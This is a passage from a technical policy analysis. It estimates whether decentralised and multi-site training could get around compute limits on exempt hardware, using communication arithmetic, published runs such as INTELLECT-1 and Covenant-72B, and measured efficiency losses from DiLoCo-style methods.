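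- Full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits
- 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

The 146-fold saving is relative to a message of 32-bit numbers. The saving is about 73-fold relative to the 16-bit numbers that many training systems exchange. Sevilla assumes 32-bit numbers, so 146 is the right figure to use with that calculation.

### The 5,000 years recalculated

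If DeepSeek-V3's replicas took 500 local steps between exchanges and compressed each message 146 times, the sum would be:

- 235,000 updates ÷ 500 = 470 exchanges
- 8.3 days ÷ 146 ≈ 82 minutes per exchange
- 470 × 82 minutes ≈ 27 days

If the two savings multiplied, they would cut five thousand years of communication to about a month. But the combination is untested on a model of that size, and there are good reasons to think the savings don't simply multiply.

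Lidin and colleagues used their 146-fold compression with 30 local steps, not 500. A replica that trains alone for longer changes more of its parameters by meaningful amounts, so it needs to send more corrections. Sarfi and colleagues saw this with 250 local steps. Sending 1.56 per cent of the corrections, the share used for 146-fold compression, gave a clearly worse model than DiLoCo. Sending half of them gave the best result, but that compresses the data only about 16-fold, if one extra bit per parameter marks which corrections are included.

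The number of replicas also affects how much each node downloads. Sevilla's calculation assumes that each node downloads one averaged list. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant downloaded the compressed updates of all the others and averaged them itself. With 20 replicas, that means 19 downloads per round. A central server could merge the updates first, but the merged list would be longer than any single one because different replicas select different parameters.

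The following table gives the communication time for DeepSeek-V3 under each of these assumptions, with 60 megabits a second in both directions:

| Local steps | Compression | Updates each node downloads | Communication time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1, averaged | 5,000 years |
| 500 | None | 1, averaged | 11 years |
| 500 | 146-fold | 1, averaged | 27 days |
| 500 | 16-fold | 1, averaged | 8 months |
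| 30 | 146-fold | 1, averaged | 15 months |
| 500 | 146-fold | 19, separate | 9 months |
| 30 | 146-fold | 19, separate | 12 years |

The last row is closest to what Lidin and colleagues did, and its twelve years would be far too long. But most of that time is spent on downloads, and many home connections download much faster than they upload. Downloading at 500 megabits a second would cut the twelve years to about two. A secret developer with a business connection at each site would finish even sooner. The month is therefore a best case for a home line, but slow connections no longer rule out a run of this size, even though the 5,000-year figure suggests they do.

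The published timings of the Covenant-72B run are hard to use as a check on the arithmetic above. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds per exchange, with no participant uploading faster than 110 megabits a second or downloading faster than 500. If each compressed update was about 16 gigabits, as calculated above, then at those speeds uploading one would take 143 seconds and downloading 19 would take ten minutes. The numbers would roughly agree if the speeds were in megabytes a second, eight times as fast, in which case the participants had much better connections than an ordinary household.

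### Mixed and unreliable hardware

In most of these methods, every replica has to finish its local steps before any can start the next round, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. That would be a nuisance in any collection of exempt hardware, which is likely to include chips of different ages at sites with no overnight staff.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the need to wait. Each group of chips, which they call a learner, trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer. The syncer runs on ordinary processors and needs no AI chips. When a fragment of the model is due for an exchange, the process is:

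1. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that have reported. A single learner is enough, but if there is time to spare, the syncer allows a short grace period for others to catch up.
2. It averages the versions, with more weight for learners that have processed more text and have done so in fewer steps.
3. It applies the outer step and sends out the new fragment.
4. Each learner replaces its own version when the new one arrives. A learner that has been offline for a long time first copies the current state from another learner.

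The team tested this on two generations of Google's AI chips, where the slowest learners ran 18 per cent behind the fastest. When the system waited for every learner, it did useful work only 84 per cent of the time. Accepting whichever learner reported first raised that to 100 per cent but produced a worse model. With the grace period, the chips stayed busy and the model was as good as when the system waited for every learner.

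They also simulated a system with 1.2 million chips, each breaking down once a year, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. Eight learners still did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary data parallelism that carries on without the broken parts. Learners could join for a few hours and then leave, so a run could use computing power that was temporarily free.

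This is good evidence that a run can survive broken machines and mixed chips, but the conditions were easier than they would be with a collection of exempt hardware. The real experiments used thousands of chips on Google's internal network and models of up to 9 billion parameters. An 18 per cent difference in speed is also far smaller than the gap between a gaming card and an H100.

Newer methods don't need a central coordinator to synchronize the replicas. In a "gossip" method, each replica averages its parameters with a few others, and changes spread through the network over several rounds. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) combines gossip with local steps. It reports results close to DiLoCo's when connections are equally fast, and significantly better than DiLoCo's when some are slower than others. *SPICE* (Cagnasso,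 Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) adds compressed messages with error feedback, which makes it practical for each replica to contact more peers as the network grows.

### Splitting the model across nodes

Every method so far needs a complete replica of the model at each node, which seriously limits small holdings. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, one replica of DeepSeek-V3 takes 10.7 terabytes, or at least 135 H100s. An exempt cluster of 16 H100s has 1.28 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough for about 80 billion parameters with no room left to process text. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes has room for 1.5 billion. Developers can fit somewhat more by storing numbers in fewer bits or moving some of the data to slower, ordinary memory. But data parallelism alone can't train a model that is too big to fit on each gaming card, however many cards join.

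The alternative is to divide the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, the first node holds the first few layers, the second node holds the next few, and so on. Text enters at the first node, and each node passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. The last node compares the prediction with the actual text, and corrections travel back through the nodes. Each node stores and updates only its own layers.

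A fixed chain of home computers would stop whenever one of them went offline. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) instead assigns several nodes to each group of layers and chooses a new path for every small batch of text. Faster nodes get more of the work. If a node disappears, its batch goes to another node with the same layers. Nodes also move from groups with spare capacity to those that fall behind. Training can continue as long as each group has at least one working node. The researchers used this method to train a model with a billion distinct parameters on cheap data-centre cards, over connections slower than 200 megabits a second.

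They also noticed that slow connections hold up training relatively less when the model is larger, an effect they call the square-cube law. In their simplified model, each node multiplies two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, and sends the result to the next node. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, but the result has only n² numbers. If n doubles, the node has eight times as much computing to do but only four times as much to send. The connection then has twice as long to deliver each number before the next node runs out of work.

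A similar relationship holds for real language models. For a given amount of text, doubling the width of the layers roughly quadruples the main part of the computation but only doubles the traffic between nodes. Data parallelism benefits less, because its messages contain one number for every parameter and so grow as fast as the model.

The law describes proportions, and total traffic still increases with model size. Covenant-72B's layers are 8,192 numbers wide, so if its developers had split it into a pipeline, the nodes would have had to send that many 16-bit numbers forward across every boundary for each token, and the same number back. A node in the middle would upload in both directions, about 262,000 bits per token. A 60-megabit-per-second line could handle 229 tokens a second, so one pipeline would need about 150 years to process the model's 1.1 trillion training tokens. Many pipelines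 could divide the training text among them, but they would also have to exchange updates.

Compression is harder in pipeline parallelism than in data parallelism. A data-parallel replica can leave something out of an update and send it in a later round. In a pipeline, the next layer uses the activations at once, so it is too late to send what was left out, and any error passes on to the layers after it. According to *ResBM* (2026), the damage gets worse as models get deeper.

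*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by changing the model instead of rounding its messages. It restricts the activations from the start to a small set of directions that all nodes know. A node can then send far fewer numbers, and the next node can reconstruct the activations in full. The researchers, who work for Long's company Pluralis, report cutting traffic by a factor of up to 100. They trained models with billions of parameters over connections as slow as 80 megabits a second, and say that training progressed as well as in a data centre. A hundredfold reduction would bring the 150 years down to a year and a half for one pipeline, or about two months for ten. As with the DeepSeek-V3 example, this calculation is for a model much larger than those tested.

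More recent work combines the two approaches. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that trained an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet, compressing both the activations within each pipeline and the updates between pipelines. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) uses Streaming DiLoCo between pipelines to adapt existing models. Some systems let nodes keep computing with slightly outdated parameters instead of waiting for the network, as *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) explains.

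There are other ways to divide the work. Many large models, including DeepSeek-V3, consist partly of separate "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. *FoMoE* (2026) uses this structure to avoid keeping a full copy of the model at every node. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) divides long texts between nodes and reports over 95 per cent less traffic at 300 megabits a second, for models of up to about a billion parameters.

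The effect of a memory limit on exempt clusters depends on which of these methods a developer needs. The limit would restrict data parallelism directly by capping the size of each replica. If the developer can split the model across sites, the same limit only raises the number of sites needed. Splitting also makes the sites much more dependent on each other, because they must exchange data for every batch of text instead of once every few hundred steps.

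### Why reinforcement learning is easier to scatter

Reinforcement learning usually comes after the main training. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which a program then scores, and the machines generating them hardly need to communicate. Each node receives the current model and some problems, works alone for minutes or hours, and returns its answers as text, which takes up very little space. It needs about two bytes of memory per parameter at 16-bit precision, compared with 16 bytes for a node that trains, because it doesn't have to store corrections to the model or records of earlier corrections.

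The generating nodes can use a slightly outdated model without doing much harm. In the asynchronous version, their copy is typically two to five updates old, so they can keep working while a new one is being sent. Epoch AI describes one run, INTELLECT-2, in which the scattered nodes that generated answers used four times as much computing as the nodes that trained the model on those answers.

The main traffic is new parameters being sent to the generating nodes. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, each new copy was 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach those nodes, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). Sending the same copy over a 60-megabit-per-second line would take over two hours.

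Much of this traffic is unnecessary. Reinforcement learning makes very small corrections to the parameters, and many of them disappear when the computer rounds each parameter to 16 bits. Parameters whose stored values have not changed do not need to be sent again. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that sending only the changed values reduces the message by a factor of 32 to 54, and by up to about 100 with further compression. The receiving node still ends up with exactly the same parameters as if it had downloaded all of them. With a hundredfold reduction, sending the 62-gigabyte update over the 60-megabit line would take less than a minute and a half.

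Commercial developers already spread this kind of work across regions. *AuroraRL* (2026) cites the coding company Cursor, whose training used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. In MIRI's draft, the rule on post-training is easier to break with scattered hardware than the rule on training a new model, because the limit is lower and additional exempt clusters could do most of the computing and send back answers over ordinary connections. The developer would still need one place, or a few well-connected ones, with enough memory to train the model on those answers.

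## What has been trained on scattered hardware so far

In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B called it the largest model that separate owners had trained together over the internet. By the usual rule of thumb, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens). That is about a thousandth of the Grok 4 estimate, but nearly half of the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. The main decentralised runs with published details are:

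| Run | Model | Training compute | Participants and hardware | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 30 approved sponsors; up to 14 machines at once, each with 8 H100s | 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning only | Open to anyone; over 800 nodes, gaming cards allowed | Internet |
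| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion parameters | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP at the version tested | Approved participants | Internet |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Open to anyone; 17 machines on average, each with at least 8 B200s | 110 megabits a second up, 500 down, as reported |

Large companies have also trained models across several of their own sites, using far more chips and much faster connections. Those projects raise a different problem for exemptions.

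### INTELLECT-1 and machines below the limit

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that grew from four machines to 14, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. The sponsors included AI companies such as Hugging Face and some people known only by their online names, but all of them supplied data-centre machines rather than home computers.

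Each machine had eight H100s, half of MIRI's exempt limit. At the speeds the developers reported, one machine running for all 42 days would have done about 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft. The whole network did six times as much. This is a small case of aggregation, in which machines that would each be exempt together passed the monitoring threshold. A few of the data centres may have held enough machines to exceed the exempt limit by themselves.

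The exchanges took up little of the time. The machines trained alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges of updates. When all the machines were in the United States, an exchange typically took 103 seconds, so the chips were computing 96 per cent of the time. With European machines included, an exchange took 382 seconds and the share fell to 86 per cent; with Asian machines as well, it took 469 seconds and the share fell to 83 per cent.

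Keeping the network together was harder. At the reported speeds, 112 H100s would have finished in under three weeks, so the network must have been well below full size for much of the run. Whenever a machine joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. When four of twelve machines dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. Connections also slowed without warning, so a program kept measuring them and changed the order in which the machines passed on their updates.

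### Covenant-72B and open membership

INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience 40B accepted only approved contributors. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with a suitable machine and rewarded contributors through the Bittensor blockchain. Strangers who are paid for updates have a reason to send poor or copied ones, so the project needed a way to check their work.

Lidin and colleagues describe a validator that tests a sample of the updates in each round. The validator measures how well the model predicts a small amount of text before and after applying an update. It also checks whether the update helps more on the text assigned to that contributor than on other text. If the update helps less on the assigned text, the contributor probably copied someone else's work or trained on the wrong data, and gets a negative score. The software also scales down unusually large updates so no single contributor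 can dominate the average.

On average, 24.4 machines sent in an update each round and the project used 16.9 of those updates, so nearly a third went unused. Some of this surplus was deliberate, because the project capped each round at 20 updates and kept extra machines ready to replace any that left. A secret developer who owned every machine could trust them all and would avoid most of the waste.

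At least 70 accounts contributed over the run, averaging less than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP each. The average contribution was below MIRI's monitoring threshold, but the whole run was 48 times the threshold. There may have been more than 70 owners, since accounts can change hands, or fewer, since one firm may have held several accounts.

Covenant-72B is a weaker example than INTELLECT-1 of combining exempt hardware, because its machines were too powerful to be exempt. NVIDIA rates a B200 at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a machine with eight B200s comes to about 18 H100-equivalents, just above MIRI's limit of 16. The project needed machines of roughly this size because each one held a full replica of the model, which takes about 1.15 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter.

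The published settings also make it possible to check how fast the network was. Each machine processed about 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute round, followed by 70 seconds of communication. With 20 machines, the sum is:

- 20 × 11.8 million tokens × 6 × 72 billion ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

In December 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the same network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. That estimate is probably ten times too high, unless the network then had much more hardware than Lidin and colleagues describe. Even at their full rated speed, 160 B200s could perform only about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second. On the lower figure, the network was nearly 4,000 times slower than a frontier data centre.

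At its average size, the network would have needed about 80 days to train on the 1.1 trillion tokens. Fewer machines took part than planned, and the developers had to extend the training schedule to reach their target. This fits Sevilla's view that decentralised projects will have more trouble finding chips than connecting them.

Anyone could join the network, which made it more open than INTELLECT-1, but it still depended on a few central services and so could be shut down. Contributors exchanged their updates through storage accounts at the internet company Cloudflare, and the validator determined which updates counted. A government that wanted to stop the run could have started with either the storage accounts or the validator.

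### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two other decentralised models and several models trained in ordinary data centres. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the seven tests. MMLU consists of exam questions on many subjects, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. The compute figures are estimates based on the rule of thumb.

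| Model | Where trained | Training compute | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion) | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience (40 billion) | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 (65 billion) | Data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
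| Llama 2 (70 billion) | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B beat the large Llama 2 on MMLU and came close to it on the science questions, with little more than half the compute. But Meta had released Llama 2 more than two and a half years earlier, in July 2023, and developers had learned a lot about training data since then. Covenant-72B's training data was mostly a newer, carefully filtered collection of web pages, followed by a smaller set of higher-quality text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect.

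The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite would reduce the compute needed to match Llama 2 by a factor of about 19 over 32 months, to roughly 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B used about ten times that. Slow connections can't account for all of this difference, since it also reflects the developers' choices about data and model design. Still, the difference makes matching a 2023 model in 2026 weak evidence that decentralised training is as efficient as ordinary training.

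K2, which a group called LLM360 released in May 2024, is a somewhat fairer comparison because it used only slightly more compute than Covenant-72B. The two models score about the same on the basic tests. After further training for conversation, K2 did much better on school mathematics problems (79.0 per cent against 63.9), while Covenant-72B did better on a harder mathematics test (26.3 against 19.1) and at following instructions. A decentralised network therefore produced a model roughly as good as one that a data centre had produced with similar compute almost two years earlier.

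Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1's overall score would be close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese coding model that came out at about the same time and used a similar amount of training compute. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised methods seem to reduce quality only modestly. Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to establish this, especially as one of them specialises in code.

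The finished chat version of INTELLECT-1 is less useful as evidence because some of its improvement over the original depended on a much larger training run elsewhere. Its developers improved it with outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, a model 40 times as large that Meta had trained in the ordinary way. When Jaghouar and colleagues tested both versions on MMLU, the chat version scored 49.9 per cent and the original 37.5 per cent.

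Consilience shows that a large amount of compute doesn't guarantee a good model. It had used more than three times as much compute as the small Llama 2 but scored lower on all three tests, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. However, the tested version came from an unfinished run, and developers often save their best data for the end of training. The test results also come from a competing project.

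Covenant-72B is still far behind large contemporary models in scale. MIRI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released seven months before the Covenant-72B paper, took about ten times as much compute to train.

### Gaming cards and volunteers

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used data-centre chips, so neither shows what home computers could do. INTELLECT-2 comes closer. The project used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems to improve an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). Contributors' machines generated attempted answers, while trusted central machines updated the model. Epoch AI counted more than 800 contributing nodes.

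The developers say that consumer-grade cards could do the contributors' part, but one ordinary gaming card would not be enough. The model has 32 billion parameters and takes up about 64 gigabytes in the 16-bit form the project used, so a contributor would need at least three 24-gigabyte cards. Some gaming enthusiasts and former cryptocurrency miners own that many, but most households don't.

The project's checks prevented contributors from saving memory by using a smaller or more heavily rounded model. Each machine had to send a kind of fingerprint of its intermediate results, and a central computer recalculated a sample to see whether the results matched. Checking an answer could be up to 100 times faster than producing it, and creating the fingerprints slowed contributors by only about 1 per cent. The software also chose each contributor's problems by a fixed formula, so nobody could pick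 the easy ones, and it looked for answers cut short to save work.

The developers report that the resulting model was better than QwQ-32B, the model they started from, which someone else had trained. This is no evidence that gaming cards could train a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch. The result is more relevant to MIRI's separate limit on post-training.

INTELLECT-2 also relied on central systems that Prime Intellect could have turned off to end the run. Relay servers sent out new versions of the model, and a central program invited each machine to join and gave it work. According to Epoch AI, the company trained in a centralised setting for its next and larger project, INTELLECT-3, which fits Sevilla's argument about incentives.

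Pluralis, Long's company, has done the most to adapt pre-training to small devices. Epoch AI's survey mentions two Pluralis models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 7.5 billion that the company trained through a volunteer network. Because Pluralis splits each model among the nodes, five 24-gigabyte cards could together hold the roughly 120 gigabytes that a 7.5-billion-parameter model needs during training. Covenant-72B would need 48 such cards for one replica, not counting memory for the text being processed, and many more to finish training in a reasonable time.

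The evidence for training on consumer hardware is therefore much more limited than the headline figures for decentralised training suggest. Networks of independent owners have trained models with tens of billions of parameters, but the largest well-documented model was trained on some of the most powerful chips on sale. The Pluralis runs are more relevant to concerns about laptops and gaming cards, but they are about a tenth of the size.

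### One developer with several sites

Companies with their own data centres can avoid most of these difficulties, because they don't have to recruit strangers or check strangers' work, and they can pay for fast cables between sites. By 2024 they also had good reasons to train across several sites. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, wrote that the leading clusters had reached 100,000 chips and that training at a single site was nearing its limits because of power supplies, permits and construction times. They described OpenAI's plan to train across several data centres as an attempt to overtake Google.

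The technical notes *multicluster training* quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Gemini was "trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Within a site, Google joined its own AI chips in groups of 4,096. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google later used ordinary data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings.

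Training can also work over longer distances. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in one data centre, and then on about 1,500 chips in each of two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart. Training across the two sites was more than 96 per cent as fast as training at one. The model was much larger than any in the decentralised group, but NVIDIA was demonstrating its own software, and the result covers speed, not the quality of a finished model.

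Smaller firms have started to offer similar links. StorageReview describes a project by the cloud company WhiteFiber that connects two clusters of NVIDIA H200 chips 84 kilometres apart at up to 111.2 terabits a second. DriveNets, a supplier describing its own product, calls it the first commercial AI supercluster to work over a long distance. The project suggests that multi-site training will not remain limited to the largest companies.

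Epoch AI has outlined how far the approach might go, with a hypothetical network of 23 data centres in the eastern United States. Each would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable would connect them. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million chips. At 30 per cent utilisation, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

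To test the design, Epoch AI assumed an enormous model with 72 trillion parameters that shares its gradients after every step. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Training uses 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million updates.
2. To finish in 100 days, the sites have about 4.8 seconds for each update.
3. Light needs about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre.
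4. At 6 million gigabits a second, sending the gradients takes roughly another 200 milliseconds.

The exchange therefore takes less than 5 per cent as long as the computing, so the run would last at most five days longer than at a single site. The cables and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built such a network. The chosen power plants may not be available, and permits to lay cables across many states would be hard to get. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because a ring of sites has more parts that can fail.

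### What this means for limits on each site

The NVIDIA test shows most clearly how a limit on each site can fail. If a rule exempted every site with up to 2,000 chips, the run on 3,072 chips in one data centre would have to be registered, but the run split between two data centres would not, although it trained the same model almost as fast. If the limit applied to each building instead, Google's run across neighbouring buildings could raise the same problem at a much larger scale.

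Measuring compute at each site does little to catch a large distributed run. If a developer divided a run the size of Grok 4's equally among 23 sites, each would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below California's threshold of 10²⁶, even though the whole run would be about five times the threshold. A rule has to cover the compute of the whole run, as California's does, or treat the connected sites as one cluster.

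MIRI's draft does the second of these wherever the connection is faster than 25 gigabits a second. WhiteFiber's link is more than 4,000 times that speed, and each link in Epoch AI's design is 240,000 times that speed. An inspector who found the cable would not have to prove what the chips were doing.

A developer could use slower connections by letting each site train for more steps between exchanges. If the sites in Epoch AI's design exchanged results every 500 steps, they would have about 40 minutes for each transfer instead of a quarter of a second. They would then need about 480 gigabits a second, or 120 with the 4-bit messages of Streaming DiLoCo. Both figures are still above MIRI's line, and nobody has tested the method on a model of that size. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need about 3 gigabits a second under the same assumptions, well below the line.

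Dedicated cables make little sense for small holdings. On Epoch AI's figures, laying fibre costs about $60,000 a kilometre, so eight kilometres would cost as much as the 16 H100s in one exempt cluster did in 2025. Someone combining such clusters would more likely use ordinary internet connections, as INTELLECT-1 did. INTELLECT-1's fastest link carried 4 gigabits a second, so MIRI's bandwidth condition would not have applied, and only the condition about chips working together could have.

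## How much efficiency is lost

The efficiency factor of a scattered network is the compute one well-connected cluster would need to train an equally good model, divided by the compute the network uses. If the network uses 10²⁵ FLOP and a single cluster could match the result with 4 × 10²⁴, the factor is 0.4, and the network needs 2.5 times as much compute. The chips in INTELLECT-1 were computing for 83 to 96 per cent of the time, but that range doesn't measure how much their work improved the model.

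A scattered network can lose compute in five ways:

- Chips wait for data from other sites.
- Replicas drift apart when they train alone for too long.
- An average over many replicas gives a worse update than the same text would give in one cluster.
- Compressed messages leave out part of each update.
- Sites with little memory can hold only a small model, which gains less and less from further training.

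A developer can often reduce one loss only by increasing another. Training locally for longer reduces waiting but lets the replicas drift further apart, and sending fuller messages improves the updates but takes more time.

### Measurements with up to eight replicas

In the most thorough comparison, Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google trained the same models on the same amount of text with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo (*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, 2025). They used seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas with 30 local steps between exchanges. For each combination they tried many settings and kept the best result. They then trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters on at most four replicas, using settings predicted from the smaller models.

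Nearly all the models were trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter. Earlier research, usually known as Chinchilla scaling, found that this ratio gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of compute.

The researchers measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1 per cent higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. These differences look trivial, but loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even a small one is expensive to make up. The curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training gives a rough exchange rate, with N for the number of parameters:

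- Loss ≈ 18.1 × N^−0.0953
- Compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so loss is proportional to compute^−0.048
- Compute needed to make up a loss 1 per cent too high: 1.01^(1 ÷ 0.048) ≈ 1.23 times as much

Making up for a loss that is 1 per cent too high therefore takes about 23 per cent more compute. The next table uses this rate to convert the measured losses into compute. A figure of 1.25 means that DiLoCo would need 25 per cent more compute to match ordinary training, and a figure below 1 means that DiLoCo did better.

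| Model size | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.15 | 1.51 | 2.23 |
| 550 million | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 10 billion | 0.96 | 1.06 | Not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model gets larger. With two replicas it disappears. Part of the reason is that DiLoCo's outer step improves training even with one replica, and a developer with a single cluster could use it too. But at 10 billion parameters, two replicas reached exactly the same loss as one, so splitting the run in two carried no measurable penalty.

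With four replicas, the penalty seems to stop shrinking as models grow. The loss was about 0.3 per cent too high at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The two larger models used predicted settings, and careful tuning might have improved them, but these results don't support the idea that the penalty vanishes in a large enough model.

### Waiting, drift and compression

Charles and colleagues also simulated how fast a connection must be to keep chips computing 95 per cent of the time. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, ordinary data parallelism needed 687 gigabits a second. Without compression, DiLoCo needed 72 with 100 local steps and 28 with 300. They assumed powerful sites that finish a step in 20 seconds. A small site with the same share of the text would take much longer per step, so it would have more time to send the update.

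Training can also continue while an update is in transit, but this can make the model worse, depending on the method. *LACCO* (2026) compared several methods on a model with 134 million parameters. In one, Eager DiLoCo, replicas continue training based partly on their own updates. This did almost no harm with two replicas, but with 16 the loss was nearly 10 per cent higher than when the replicas waited for one another. The paper's proposed method stayed within 1 per cent of ordinary DiLoCo at every number of replicas.

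The evidence on drift is mixed. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* lengthened the interval from 30 local steps to 240, with eight replicas of a 178-million-parameter model. The loss rose by 2 per cent, which would take about 50 per cent more compute to make up. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that larger models tolerated long intervals better. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* found the opposite with intervals of 1,000 steps, which barely affected a 160-million-parameter model but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It trained the smallest model on different text, and its longest interval was over three times that of Charles and colleagues, so both results may be right. But nobody can yet assume that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would tolerate long intervals.

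Compression may waste very little compute, although the evidence for large models is limited. In his model of scattered training, Rahman assumes that compressing updates 150-fold wastes only 1 per cent of the compute. He bases this on the Covenant-72B training run, but the published comparisons for that run are with models trained on other data, not with the same model trained without compression.

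Smaller experiments gave mixed results. Cagnasso and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with eight replicas that sent only about 6 per cent of their parameters in each message. The loss was 2.368, compared with 2.367 when the replicas sent everything. They also tested SparseLoCo, the compression method behind Covenant-72B, on a model with 134 million parameters. Its loss was 3 per cent higher than in ordinary training, which would nearly double the compute needed. But SparseLoCo is a rival to their own method, and they made it exchange updates after every step, which its designers didn't intend. Some of the extra loss may also have come from using eight replicas.

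### Adding more replicas

Exempt clusters are small, so a large training run would need far more than eight replicas. Sevilla of Epoch AI read Google's results as showing that going from one node to eight costs about 1.5 times the compute. Naively, he wrote, 10,000 nodes would then need about six times as much. The calculation assumes that every eightfold increase in nodes costs another factor of 1.5:

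- 10,000 ≈ 8^4.43
- 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

The factor of 1.5 matches results for models of about 550 million parameters, and the exchange rate above gives about 1.4 for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Sevilla doesn't consider a sixfold loss of efficiency trivial, but he thinks developers could make up for it with longer training or more hardware.

The weak point is the assumption that the factor stays constant. Google tested only up to eight replicas, while *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* tested up to 128. It used DiLoCo and an improved version, IsoLoCo, with 30 local steps, and gave each run the same total compute as an ordinary training run. The next table converts its losses into the compute needed to match ordinary training and compares the results with Sevilla's rule.

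| Replicas | Sevilla's rule | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 25 | 7.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The rule works well at eight replicas and badly beyond that. With DiLoCo, each doubling of the number of replicas loses more efficiency than the one before. The larger figures are rough because the exchange rate comes from models trained on different text, but no reasonable conversion would reduce 25 to 2.6. IsoLoCo loses much less efficiency, and both methods do better with the larger model. However, IsoLoCo's figures slightly understate the loss, since a single cluster could use IsoLoCo too. Compared with one replica trained by IsoLoCo, 64 replicas of the larger model need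 about 2.7 times the compute, not 1.9.

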